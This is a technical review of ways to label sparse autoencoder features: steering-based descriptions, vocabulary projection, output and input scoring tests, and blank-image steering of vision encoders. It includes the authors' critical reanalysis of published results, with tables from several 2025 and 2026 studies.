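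A weakness of TokenChange is that averaging favours tokens the feature promotes everywhere, even if only slightly. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a feature raises "lenses" by 8 immediately after the word "contact", which happens at 2 of the 1,024 positions, and raises "the" by 0.1 at every position. The averages are 0.016 and 0.1, so "the" ranks higher. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that steering effects vary with the prompt and sometimes oppose the intended direction. It proposes measuring whether a feature has one reusable effect, a few related ones, or no consistent effect, which an average can't show.

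Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that both methods need two to three orders of magnitude less computation than example search. This is right for VocabProj, which takes one matrix multiplication per feature, but for TokenChange it depends on the number of features. Their estimate for example search assumes a corpus of 25,000 passages of 128 tokens, or 3.2 million tokens, and one pass over it records every feature. TokenChange needs a separate run of 1,024 tokens for each feature, so at about 3,100 features it needs about as much computation as example search. Many SAEs have at least five times that many features in a single layer.

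### Scoring a description against steered text

A description of what a feature promotes is a prediction about what the model will write under steering, so one can test it by steering the model again. Paulo and colleagues call their version intervention scoring. For each of 30 prompts, the subject model writes up to eight tokens with the feature amplified and up to eight without. A scorer (the base version of Llama 3.1 8B) then reads each passage, followed by a sentence stating that the passage contains an amplified amount of something. The score depends on how probable the scorer finds the description z as the end of that sentence:

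S = average of [log p(z | steered text) − log p(z | normal text)]

If the scorer gives "reputation" a probability of 0.02 after a steered passage and 0.0005 after a normal one (again invented numbers), this pair contributes log(0.02 / 0.0005), or about 3.7.

The descriptions come from a procedure much like TokenChange, except that the explainer gets a separate list of promoted tokens for each of ten prompts instead of one averaged list. Paulo and colleagues also replace neutral prompts with passages that activate the feature, cutting each one off at the first active token, so they boost a feature the model is already using. This probably produces more natural effects, but the method still needs a corpus, and they leave out features active on fewer than 200 of the corpus's 10 million tokens.

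The strength of the intervention needs care, because a strong enough push makes almost any feature look easy to explain. If the model writes the same word over and over regardless of the prompt, the scorer will find that word very probable as a description. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at a fixed strength, and they define strength by the size of the effect on the output, not by the multiplier. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's normal next-token probabilities p and its steered ones q:

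KL = Σ p(t) log [p(t) / q(t)]

The divergence is zero when steering changes nothing. For a model that normally splits its probability evenly between two words, a divergence of 0.25 means steering has shifted the split to about 81 to 19, and 0.5 means about 90 to 10. The same multiplier can barely affect the model for one feature and overwhelm it for another, so Paulo and colleagues search for the multiplier that produces the target divergence for each feature.

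This makes features comparable, but it also means that no feature can show zero effect. A feature with little influence on the output gets a bigger and bigger multiplier until the probabilities have moved far enough, which may push its value well beyond any it takes on real text. If the feature has no clear role in the output, the change will probably be incoherent and the score low.

Paulo and colleagues tested the score on Gemma 2 9B. Features from a trained SAE scored higher than random directions, whose effects remained uninterpretable even in late layers. In the BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, by contrast, the sentences that most activated random directions looked as coherent as those for real neurons. The two studies used different models and measures, but coherent steered text looks like better evidence that a direction means something than coherent top-activating sentences.

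They also expected some features to be hard to describe from inputs but easy from outputs, like the "reputation" feature they found in layer 32. In that layer, features whose search-based descriptions scored badly had somewhat higher intervention scores, but the correlation was slight, and they found little in early layers or in the last one. A bad search-based description is therefore only weak evidence that an output-based one will do better.

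### The three-way test

Gur-Arieh and colleagues turned the same idea into a multiple-choice question. The subject model continues three short openings ("I think", "We" and "The explanation is simple:") for up to 25 tokens each at four settings of the feature, which produces 12 texts. Two settings are positive and two are negative, chosen to give KL divergences of 0.25 and 0.5. The model generates 12 texts in the same way for each of two randomly chosen features. GPT-4o mini then reads the description and picks which of the three sets fits it best, so random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

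They also tried divergences of 0.5 and 1 on 800 features. The scores were similar, but more of the text broke down into repetition, so they kept the lower values.

The published example uses a feature described as "urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions". When the feature is amplified, the model complains that flies in restaurants have become an epidemic and reports an invasion of worms in a barn. When the feature is steered negatively, the model writes about films and user expectations, and nothing in those texts relates to the description. SAEs with a ReLU never produce negative activations, so half the judge's material comes from settings that do not occur naturally. Negative steering may still be useful. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind a chatbot's personas, steers in both directions because some features have two seemingly unrelated effects. For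 example, certain narrative features bring out the model's Assistant persona when steered negatively.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested whether a description predicts which inputs activate the feature. Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the first five activate the feature more strongly, on average, than the other five.

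They applied both tests to 4,160 features from Gemma-2 2B, 2,560 from Llama 3.1 8B and 2,880 from GPT-2 small, as well as 2,560 neurons from the Instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the SAEs decompose the residual stream, and others decompose the output of the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token position separately. Each score is the percentage of descriptions that pass, and most have a margin of error of two to three points.

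| Features | Input: example search | Input: VocabProj | Input: TokenChange | Output: example search | Output: VocabProj | Output: TokenChange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, residual stream | 56.6 | 50.1 | 44.7 | 49.2 | 56.5 | 54.9 |
| Gemma-2 2B, MLP | 50.4 | 20.9 | 22.3 | 35.1 | 37.2 | 40.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual stream | 30.3 | 18.2 | 21.4 | 71.8 | 64.2 | 72.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP | 56.4 | 20.2 | 25.4 | 49.6 | 48.2 | 53.1 |
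| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 85.6 | 71.2 | 74.0 | 36.9 | 45.8 | 43.8 |
| GPT-2 small, residual stream | 44.4 | 23.7 | 25.4 | 44.1 | 42.8 | 43.4 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP | 39.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 34.0 | 38.3 | 36.5 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that input-based methods win the input test and output-based methods win the output test across all models and feature types. The results support the first claim well, since example search leads the input test in every row, by 6 to 33 points. They support the second less well. On the output test, the better of the two output-based methods leads by 7 points on Gemma's residual features and by 9 on Llama's neurons, but it has no lead on the residual features of Llama or GPT-2. On Llama's residual features, VocabProj is almost 8 points behind example search.

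Even the successful descriptions identify the feature only some of the time. If the judge guesses at random among the three sets whenever it doesn't recognise the right one, scores of 49.2% and 56.5% mean that it recognised the right set for about 24% and 35% of features, respectively.

### What a win on one's own test is worth

TokenChange and the output test make nearly the same measurement. Both clamp the feature in the same model and look at which words become more common, and the judge is instructed to look for the description's literal words as well as its themes. Example search has the same advantage on the input test, where a description drawn from activating text is scored on whether it produces more activating text. Each method is, in effect, tested on new samples of the kind of data it started from. A win shows that the method summarised those data competently, but not that the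 data were the right place to look for the feature's meaning.

Scores on the opposite test are more informative, because a method has no such advantage there. On the output test, descriptions from example search score well above chance for residual features, especially Llama's (71.8%), so the text that activates these features reveals a good deal about what they promote. For MLP features in Gemma and GPT-2, and for Llama's neurons, example search scores between 34 and 37%, close to chance. VocabProj comes within 7 points of example search at predicting what activates Gemma's residual features, without running the model on any text. It may help that Gemma uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, but GPT-2 does too, and VocabProj does badly there.

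The input scores are harder to compare between rows. An SAE feature's activation is usually zero on unrelated sentences, so a wrong description tends to produce a tie at zero, which counts as a failure. A neuron's activation is rarely exactly zero, so a wrong description of a neuron would probably pass about half the time. This makes the 71 to 74% for Llama's neurons less impressive than it looks.

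Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose combining the methods. When the explainer received the activating text and both token lists for Gemma's residual features, its descriptions scored 66.6% on inputs and 64.9% on outputs, better than any single method on either test. Joining the three finished descriptions instead gave 57.7% and 66.9%. Part of this gain arises because a description that covers both inputs and outputs contains what raises the score on each test. But more material does not always help. When the explainer received the activating text along with VocabProj's tokens, the output score was 52%, lower than with the tokens alone.

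Six graduate students who rated descriptions of 100 Gemma features reached similar conclusions. They preferred example search on inputs, VocabProj on outputs and the combination on both, though VocabProj's advantage was smaller than in the automatic test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think the students may have missed subtle changes spread over many texts. Like detection scoring, the output test can pass a vague description, because the description only has to fit the right set of texts slightly better than it fits the sets from two random features.

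### How often the two kinds of description disagree

Gur-Arieh and colleagues manually compared the descriptions from example search and VocabProj for 100 Gemma features, half from the residual stream and half from MLPs.

| Relation | Share | Example search | VocabProj |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | Genres of storytelling, such as horror, drama and fantasy | Genres in stories and media, especially horror and suspense |
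| Composition: each describes a different part of one function | 23% | Political events and milestones | Days, weeks, weekends and months |
| Abstraction: VocabProj's is broader | 23% | Bird species and wildlife activities | Birdwatching and ornithology |
| Different | 13% | Notable places, organisations and events | Self-reflection, purpose and generalisation |

The "war" feature for business competition is a case of composition, and so is the feature for political events in the table, which the blog post *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* explains more fully. The political events feature is most active on words like "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral", and the tokens it promotes include "day", "week" and "year". It seems to prepare the model to write phrases such as "election year" and "inauguration day". For features like this,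 a description of what activates the feature and a description of what it promotes are each right about half of what it does.

TokenChange's description of the feature in the last row centres on the word "general", so the philosophical themes in the other description could be the explainer's attempt to make sense of a few loosely related tokens. The comparison covers only descriptions that had passed both tests, so outright disagreement is probably more common than 13% among all features.

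### Reviving dead features

A feature is dead if it is never active in the corpus, and up to 29% of the features in some Gemma-2 SAEs are dead. Example search can't be used to describe them, but VocabProj and TokenChange can, because both start from the feature's vector.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues used this method to look for inputs that example search had missed. They took 1,850 features from Gemma-2 2B that were dead according to Neuronpedia's data. For each one, Gemini wrote 150 sentences based on the output-based descriptions, and a program built another 1,450 prompts by stringing together tokens from the two lists. They counted a feature as revived if any of the 1,600 prompts activated it. They revived 62% of the residual features and 9.1% of the MLP features.

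In one successful case, VocabProj described a feature in layer 23 as about games, players and game mechanics. A sentence about "Player Agency" and branching narratives activated the feature, and amplifying it made the model write about game tutorials and a night of bowling. The description fit both the text that activated the feature and the feature's effect on the output, and example search could not have labelled this feature.

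Most revivals are less convincing. Only 12% came from a sentence Gemini wrote, while 73% came from a two-token prompt made up of the marker that opens every text and one token from the lists. Models rarely process such prompts in practice. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also report no control with random tokens, and with about 400 single-token prompts per feature, some features might activate on an unrelated word. The experiment shows that many of these features can activate, but it is weaker evidence that the descriptions were correct. The low figure for MLP features suggests that many of those are truly dead.

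A clear effect under steering doesn't show that the model ever uses a feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes five SAE features that never became active, so removing them changed nothing. Steering with them in the negative direction still had some of the most specific effects in the audit. A decoder vector can point in a useful direction even if the encoder never activates the feature.

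### Input features and output features

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) offer an explanation for much of this disagreement. They argue that some features mainly detect patterns in the input, and others mainly drive the output. They score every feature on both roles, starting from the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for it.

The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they run the model on the words "In my experience," and raise the feature by ten times the largest activation of any feature at that point. They then take the listed token that ranks highest in the model's predictions, with rank r and probability p, and compute

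output score = (1 − r / V) · p with steering − (1 − r / V) · p without

where V is the size of the vocabulary. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the first factor is close to 1 for any token with a real chance of coming next. The score is roughly the probability that strong steering gives to the best-placed token on the list.

In Gemma-2 2B, a layer 8 feature that detects the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Steering with it at moderate strengths has no obvious effect on a story that begins "She saw", and at high strength the model writes "school" repeatedly. A layer 22 feature has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. The logit lens maps it to forms of "hair", and steering with it at the right strength makes the model write fluently about a girl whose hair is a mess.

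The repeated "school" makes sense if the feature signals to later layers that the current word is "primary", because the model then predicts what usually comes next. An explainer that read only the steered text would call this a feature about schools, but it detects the word "primary" and promotes "school" only indirectly. Even the few features that score high on both measures behave this way. Steering with a feature for "contact" produces "lenses", and steering with one for "mission" produces "statement".

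Among 2,600 features from Gemma-2 2B and 4,200 from Gemma-2 9B, those in the first half of the model typically had high input scores, and those in the last third typically had high output scores. Features in between scored low on both, and few features scored high on both. Explaining a feature by the effects of amplifying it should therefore work best in late layers. Paulo and colleagues' intervention scores also rise towards the end of the model.

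Arad and colleagues used the output score to choose features for steering. Dropping those below 0.01 removed about 60% of features, and the rest produced more of their listed tokens. This is partly circular, because the same token list defines both the score and the measure of success. AxBench is a better check, because a language model judges whether the steered text contains the intended concept, reads fluently and follows instructions. Using only features that scored at least 0.1 raised the overall result from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 of Gemma-2 9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement, but that is relative to the lower figures originally published with AxBench. Filtering alone improved the result by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found,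 across several methods and tasks, that statistics about when features activate are not enough to pick the best ones for steering.

### When amplification seems to do nothing

A feature with a low output score, or with no visible effect on the text, may still have a meaning or function. The score counts only tokens on the logit lens list, so it can miss effects. For example, the "primary" feature scores almost zero even though amplifying it can fill a whole passage with "school".

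Besides influencing the next word, a feature can affect attention, the mechanism by which a layer brings in information from earlier tokens. It might change which earlier tokens a position attends to, or how much later positions attend to that position. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) identified candidates for both kinds of feature using only the weights of the SAE and the model, then removed each one while the model processed text that activated it. Removing a feature that seemed to control which earlier tokens a position attends to typically changed the attention pattern at least 43 times as much as removing a comparable feature. For features that seemed to attract attention from later positions, the typical ratio was between 9 and 37.

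In most layers of the two Gemma models studied, the features most involved in attention tended not to promote a recognisable group of tokens. VocabProj would therefore return a meaningless list of tokens for many of them. Amplifying them after "I think" might show nothing either, because the prompt gives the model almost no earlier text to attend to.

Some features may also need a different prompt, or steering in the negative direction. Others may be artefacts of the SAE's training. These cases can't be distinguished from the steered text alone. For a feature in an early or middle layer, it is usually better to start with the passages that activate it, and if amplification has no visible effect, that is mainly a reason to check those passages.

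## Steering an image encoder and asking the language model what it sees

When researchers steer a language model, they alter the same network that writes the text. A vision-language model answers questions about pictures using two networks, an image encoder that processes the picture and a language model that writes the answer. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) steered a feature in the encoder while it processed a blank picture, then asked the unaltered language model to describe the picture.

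### How the two networks fit together

The image encoder is usually a transformer too. It cuts the picture into a grid of small patches, turns each patch into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, so every patch position has its own residual stream. A trained map then converts the encoder's output into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words. The language model receives these visual tokens and the text prompt as one sequence, and predicts the next word from it (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, 2026).

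The map from an image encoder to a language model can be linear. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes an earlier system that joined an existing encoder to an existing language model this way. Only the map needed training, and the combined system could caption images.

A change inside the encoder therefore affects the language model as a change in the picture's contents would. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* reports that intervening on SAE features in CLIP, a widely used image encoder, steers what the vision-language model LLaVA writes, without changing LLaVA's language model. Ferrando and colleagues use the same kind of intervention to label features.

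### One run with a blank image

They studied the encoders of two open models, Gemma 3 27B and InternVL3-14B. Gemma's encoder has 4,096 patch positions, and Google kept its weights fixed while training the language model to use it. InternVL3's encoder has 256 positions, and its developers trained it jointly with the language model. Ferrando and colleagues trained an SAE with 8,192 features on a middle layer of each encoder, using the photographs in ImageNet, and another on a later layer of Gemma's encoder. Explaining a feature takes four steps:

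1. Give the encoder a completely white image.
2. At the SAE's layer, add the feature's decoder vector d, multiplied by a strength α, at every patch position p: hₚ → hₚ + αd.
3. Let the remaining encoder layers run, and pass the result to the language model.
4. Tell the language model that the image highlights some visual or semantic element, and ask for a one-sentence description that starts "The highlighted element in the image is a".

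Black images and random noise gave similar results. Ferrando and colleagues chose the steering strength α using 500 validation features rather than tuning it for each feature, so each explanation takes a single generation. Example search takes more computation because the encoder first has to process a whole collection of photographs, and the language model then reads five images per feature instead of one.

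The paper is inconsistent about step 2. Its equations add the vector to the encoder's activations, but one sentence describes replacing the activations with the vector. Addition is almost certainly right, because Ferrando and colleagues also apply the intervention to real photographs, and the way they marked up the photographs changes the scores considerably. If the vector replaced the activations at every position, it would erase the information from the photographs, and the markup would hardly matter. On a blank image, the choice may make little difference, because with a large α the sum points mostly along d.

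### Four ways to score a label

Ferrando and colleagues scored the labels on ImageNet photographs that they had not used to write them, and on generated pictures.

- **Overlap.** A segmentation model takes the five photographs that activate the feature most and outlines whatever the label describes. If A is the set of patches inside the outline and B the set of patches where the feature is active, the score is |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, the shared area divided by the total area that the two cover. It is also known as intersection over union, or IoU.
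- **CLIP similarity.** CLIP can turn both text and images into vectors in the same space. The score is the average cosine between the label's vector and the vectors for the active regions of those five photographs.
- **Synthetic activation.** An image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5, draws pictures from the label. The score is the feature's average activation on them.
- **AUROC.** This is the probability that a picture generated from the label activates the feature more strongly than a randomly chosen photograph does.

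Overlap scores look low even for decent labels. If the feature is active on 30 patches, the outline covers 30, and 10 patches are in both, the score is 10 shared patches out of 50 distinct ones, or 0.2.

All four measures are about what activates the feature, so example search has the same advantage here as on Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input test.

The comparison includes two versions of example search. With masks, the explainer receives only the patches of each photograph where the feature is active. With heatmaps, it receives the whole photograph with those patches tinted green. The hybrid columns give results for a method that steers the encoder while it processes the same photographs.

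| | Steering | Search, masks | Search, heatmaps | Hybrid, masks | Hybrid, heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 3, middle layer** | | | | | |
| Overlap | 0.211 | 0.211 | 0.198 | 0.216 | 0.203 |
| AUROC | 0.675 | 0.723 | 0.791 | 0.788 | 0.838 |
| Synthetic activation | 0.324 | 0.330 | 0.364 | 0.461 | 0.505 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.186 | 0.190 | 0.187 | 0.193 | 0.189 |
| **Gemma 3, later layer** | | | | | |
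| Overlap | 0.204 | 0.194 | 0.186 | 0.196 | 0.183 |
| AUROC | 0.773 | 0.782 | 0.857 | 0.810 | 0.908 |
| Synthetic activation | 1.473 | 1.453 | 1.609 | 1.691 | 2.156 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.182 | 0.188 | 0.187 | 0.190 | 0.186 |
| **InternVL3, middle layer** | | | | | |
| Overlap | 0.220 | 0.224 | 0.201 | 0.228 | 0.203 |
| AUROC | 0.655 | 0.768 | 0.775 | 0.823 | 0.833 |
| Synthetic activation | 0.141 | 0.187 | 0.183 | 0.254 | 0.252 |
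| CLIP similarity | 0.191 | 0.199 | 0.187 | 0.199 | 0.191 |

In the middle layer of Gemma 3, steering and example search with masks both score 0.211 on overlap. Steering scores lower on AUROC, at 0.675 against 0.723 for masks and 0.791 for heatmaps. The gap to masks is wider on InternVL3. In Gemma's later layer, steering has the best overlap score of any method and nearly matches masks on AUROC. Arad and colleagues found that amplifying features in language models works best in late layers. The same may be true here, but two layers of one encoder are not much evidence.

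Some features may have too little effect on the encoder's output for the language model to describe them. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found that, by its own measure, only about 10 to 15% of the features in that encoder were steerable.

The CLIP scores are nearly useless for comparing methods, because they all lie between 0.182 and 0.199. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, had the same problem with 200 features from an SAE they trained on bird photographs, using activations from another encoder, DINOv3. They wrote descriptions from four sets of evidence and tested whether each description let a judge pick which of two similar photographs activated the feature more. Accuracy ranged from 62.9 to 67.3%, but the CLIP scores stayed between 0.202 and 0.204, and overlap did not track accuracy either. Chiaburu, Motzkus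 and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found that standard interpretability metrics for whole vision SAEs don't correlate with one another. For Ferrando and colleagues' labels, the two scores based on generated pictures are probably the most informative, and steering alone usually does worse on those.

### Does the description come from the feature?

Because the prompt includes the claim that the image highlights something, the language model might produce a plausible description whatever vector is used to steer the encoder. The supplement to *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* tests this with 1,000 features from the middle layer of Gemma's encoder. One control steers with a random vector of the same length as the feature's vector. The other steers with a different SAE feature and scores the resulting label against the original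 one.

| | Overlap | AUROC | Synthetic activation | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The feature's own vector | 0.204 | 0.691 | 0.353 | 0.186 |
| Random vector | 0.149 | 0.439 | 0.008 | 0.179 |
| Another feature's vector | 0.138 | 0.448 | 0.008 | 0.161 |

Pictures drawn from the true steering labels activate the feature about 44 times as strongly as pictures drawn from either control, which is good evidence that the labels, on average, contain information about the particular feature. The controls also provide more realistic baselines for the other scores. A label for the wrong feature gets an overlap of 0.138, so any label would get most of steering's 0.204. The AUROC baseline is about 0.44 rather than 0.5, perhaps because real photographs activate a typical feature slightly more than generated pictures do, since they contain more varied detail.

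Good average results do not guarantee that any individual label is correct, though. Given the prompt and a white image with no steering, the 4B and 12B versions of Gemma 3 correctly described a blank white space. The 27B version, which wrote the labels in the main experiments, described a "stylized depiction of a bird in flight" with curved wings. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the unnatural input may be the cause. If steering a feature yields a label about birds, it would be sensible to check what the model writes without steering.

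### Contextual bias

Example search can also give a feature a label that includes something the feature does not respond to. One feature in the study responds to branches, but many of the photographs that activate it also show a bird, and the label from example search was "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". Ferrando and colleagues call this error contextual bias, meaning that the explainer names something that often appears alongside whatever activates the feature. Steering on a blank image, which has no bird to mislead the explainer, gave "Dense cluster of thin, intertwining branches with small, dark berries".

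To see how common the error is, they took the 300 features whose overlap scores differed most between steering and example search. They had Gemma 3 27B sort every label into "background", "animal" or "other", then counted the features that steering labelled as background but another method labelled as an animal.

| | Example search | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, masks | 23 (7.7%) | 12 (4.0%) |
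| Gemma 3, heatmaps | 125 (41.7%) | 116 (38.7%) |
| InternVL3, masks | 19 (6.3%) | 13 (4.3%) |
| InternVL3, heatmaps | 125 (41.7%) | 117 (39.0%) |

The paper prints 47.7% for Gemma 3 with heatmaps, but 125 of 300 is 41.7%, which is also the percentage it gives for the same count on InternVL3. With this correction, the hybrid's drop to under 39% is a difference of only nine features, a less clear improvement than a drop from 47.7% would be.

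These percentages don't estimate how often example search goes wrong, since Ferrando and colleagues selected these 300 of the SAE's 8,192 features because the two methods disagreed about where the feature is active. The paper lists zero errors for steering, but the definition guarantees this, since a feature is counted only if steering called it background. If steering mistook an animal feature for a background, the table would count this as an error by example search. The counts alone therefore can't show that steering was right, though the high overlap scores of its labels suggest that it usually was in this sample.

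The masks also remove most of the bias without any steering. When the explainer is given only the active patches, the number of background features it labels as animals falls from 125 to 23 on Gemma and to 19 on InternVL3. So contextual bias seems to come mainly from showing the explainer the whole photograph, which example search doesn't require.

This may also explain why heatmaps beat masks on AUROC but lose to them on overlap in all three layers. An image generator that receives the label about a bird on a branch will draw the branch too, so a label that names the wrong object can still produce images that activate the feature. The overlap test is stricter because the segmentation model would probably outline the bird and miss most of the branches. If so, part of example search's lead on AUROC comes from describing the surroundings, and steering's labels are somewhat better than their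 AUROC suggests.

Masks can't separate two properties of the same patches, such as the colour of a feather and its texture. Gu and colleagues describe a feature that activates most strongly on photographs of birds with pale tail feathers. Judging from the photographs alone, the feature could represent the tail's colour, its pose or the bird being in flight. When they increased the feature and decoded the encoder's activations back into a picture, the tail became a brighter white, which suggests that the feature represents colour.

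Steering also seems particularly good at finding low-level features, such as surface textures and repeating patterns. Adding the same vector at every patch probably suits these features because a texture, unlike a wheel or a face, can fill a whole picture. Ferrando and colleagues chose the best label for each feature in Gemma's middle layer by a vote across the four measures. The hybrid won most often, and steering won about as often as example search, despite steering's lower averages. Some of those wins could be due to chance, since the scores are often close, but steering still appears to give the better label for many individual features.

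Such labels let researchers search for a concept by name. Earlier research had identified features for depth and perspective as unique to DINOv2, an encoder trained without text. Ferrando and colleagues searched the feature labels from Gemma's encoder, which was trained with text, and found similar features. For one of them, the label produced by steering describes a blurred, out-of-focus background that creates a sense of depth. Ferrando and colleagues call the finding anecdotal.

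### Steering while the model looks at examples

The hybrid method, which Ferrando and colleagues call Steering-informed Top-k, starts with the same five photographs as example search, marked with masks or heatmaps. While the encoder processes them, it also receives the feature's vector at every position:

hₚ(photograph) → hₚ(photograph) + αd

The language model then gets the same prompt as in example search. The photographs provide realistic content, so the model doesn't have to interpret the added vector on its own, and the vector makes the relevant part of the photographs stand out. For the branch feature, the hybrid's label was "Flowering tree branch", which omits the bird but still includes the blossoms.

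In the middle layer of Gemma 3, the hybrid's AUROC is 0.788 with masks and 0.838 with heatmaps, compared with 0.723 and 0.791 for example search. Across all three layers, the hybrid improves AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07 and synthetic activation by 16 to 40%. Both methods use the same photographs and wording, so the added vector is the only difference. More photographs probably wouldn't close the gap, because example search improves little beyond about 15,000 images.

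The paper's claim that the hybrid is the best method on every measure is too strong. With heatmaps, the hybrid has lower overlap than plain steering in all three layers, and in Gemma's later layer it scores slightly below example search on both overlap and CLIP similarity. The random-vector controls also cover only the blank image. A similar control for the hybrid would show whether the gain depends on the feature's direction, or whether disturbing the encoder changes the style of the labels in a way that happens to suit image generators.

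Gu and colleagues run a more demanding test of whether intervention adds anything to example images. Instead of a written description, the judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, is given photographs that activate a feature strongly, photographs that don't, and decoded pictures with the feature turned down and up. It then picks which of two similar new photographs activates the feature more, where guessing would be right half the time. Adding the decoded pictures to the photographs improved accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points in seven of eight settings and reduced it by 0.7 points in the eighth.

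Adding photographs that don't activate the feature to the ones that do made a bigger difference, improving accuracy by 1.7 to 6.9 points. Ferrando and colleagues' version of example search didn't include them, so some of the hybrid's advantage might disappear against a baseline that did. In Gu and colleagues' smaller test with one-sentence descriptions, the decoded pictures helped when the describer was given only activating photographs (64.7% against 62.9%), but not when it was given both kinds (67.1% against 67.3%).

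However, their decoding step is noisy, which could hide some of the benefit of steering. When they fed a decoded picture back into the encoder, the feature had moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. The hybrid avoids this step by giving the steered activations to the language model instead of decoding them into a picture.

### Using agreement to find reliable labels

Researchers can use steering to check labels they already have from example search. Ferrando and colleagues used a sentence-embedding model to measure how similar in meaning each feature's steering label was to its example-search label, and kept only the example-search labels above a chosen similarity. As they raised this threshold, the remaining labels scored better on AUROC and synthetic activation for both encoders, though CLIP similarity on Gemma did not follow this pattern.

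Filtering by agreement makes sense if the two methods tend to fail for different reasons. Example search can mislabel a branch feature as a bird feature when the photographs show both, and steering can fail because the vector has little effect or the blank input confuses the language model. The methods are unlikely to produce the same wrong label by accident, but they are not fully independent, because the same language model writes both labels. Gemma 3 27B, for example, can wrongly report a bird under both methods, in one case because the photographs contain a bird and in the other because the input is blank. The filter may also favour features that are easy to describe, such as those for common objects, and so not select only for correct labels.

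Disagreement is harder to use because it doesn't show which label is wrong. A strict filter would rightly discard the bird label for the branch feature, but it would leave the feature unlabeled even though steering had found the branches. When a feature fails the filter, testing both labels on new images would be better than discarding them.

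## Training the model to describe inserted vectors

Without training, self-explanation scored worse than example search in every comparison Pepper and colleagues ran. Part of the problem is that the prompt presents a vector from the model's middle layers as if it were a word. Researchers have tried to fix this either by learning a small correction to the vector, which leaves the model unchanged, or by training a copy of the model to answer questions about inserted vectors.

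### Why an untrained model misreads the vector

The first layer of a language model normally receives token embeddings, which are fixed vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary. A vector from layer 15 or 19 is quite different, because by then the layers have added information about the context and which words are likely to come next. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026) attributes the brittleness of Patchscopes and SelfIE to this mismatch. An SAE feature's decoder vector is even less like a token embedding, because it lacks the other features and the constant offset that make up a real activation.

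*Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) gives an example of the failure in Qwen3-4B-Instruct. It averages the model's activations on a document, inserts the average into a prompt, and lets the model continue without training it to describe inserted vectors. Given a question about the document's topic, the model answered that the document was empty. A prompt that introduced a scientific abstract worked better, but 100 of 500 outputs collapsed into repetition. Only one output collapsed when vectors from a different source were inserted into the same model and prompt.

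Changing a feature's strength can't fix the mismatch, as an invented two-dimensional example shows. Suppose the vectors the model can interpret lie near (10, 0), and a feature points along (0, 1). Multiplying the feature by α gives (0, α), which is at least 10 units from (10, 0) for any α. Adding an offset of (10, 0) gives (10, α), which is close to the interpretable vectors when α is small but can still differ from them in the feature's direction.

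The layer where the vector is inserted probably matters too. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B to describe vectors. The copies did significantly worse when the vector replaced the token embedding than when it was added after the second layer, though the researchers did not compare the two formally. They hypothesize that the first layer changes the direction of the residual stream drastically and later layers change it little, so a middle-layer vector fits in better after the first layer.

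### Learning an offset for a frozen model

Pepper and colleagues insert the vector at the embedding layer and learn the offset from data. They call their map an adapter:

f(h) = αh + b

Here h is the vector to explain, α is a single number, and b is a vector that stays the same for every input. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose vectors have 4,096 entries, training sets 4,097 numbers in total. It works as follows:

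1. Take a feature's decoder vector, scaled to length 1, and its existing label from example search.
2. Put f(h) in place of the placeholder's embedding in a prompt that asks for the placeholder's meaning.
3. Record the probability that the model gives to each token of the label.
4. Adjust α and b to raise those probabilities, without changing the model.

The training loss is the average of −log p over the label's tokens, where p is the probability the model assigns to each token. A loss of 4.83 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.8% per token, and a loss of 1.79 to about 17%.

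Pepper and colleagues compared this adapter with simpler adapters and with more flexible ones, using two kinds of vector from Llama 3.1 8B: SAE features from layer 19, with labels from Neuronpedia, and topic vectors. To make the topic vectors, they prompted the model with "Tell me about [topic]" for 49,637 Wikipedia topics, recorded the activation at the last token, and subtracted the average over all topics. Claude wrote about 17 descriptions of each topic as labels. The losses below are for vectors outside the training set.

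| Map | Trained numbers | Loss on SAE features | Loss on topic vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| h (no training) | 0 | 4.834 | 3.858 |
| αh | 1 | 4.543 | 3.523 |
| αh + b | 4,097 | 1.787 | 1.366 |
| αh + UVᵀh + b | 528,000 | 1.619 | 1.205 |
| UVᵀh + b | 528,000 | 1.646 | 1.247 |
| Wh + b | 16.8 million | 1.743 | 1.160 |

The term UVᵀh is a low-rank correction. In these rows it depends on at most 64 directions in h, whereas W is a full matrix and can map every direction to a different one.

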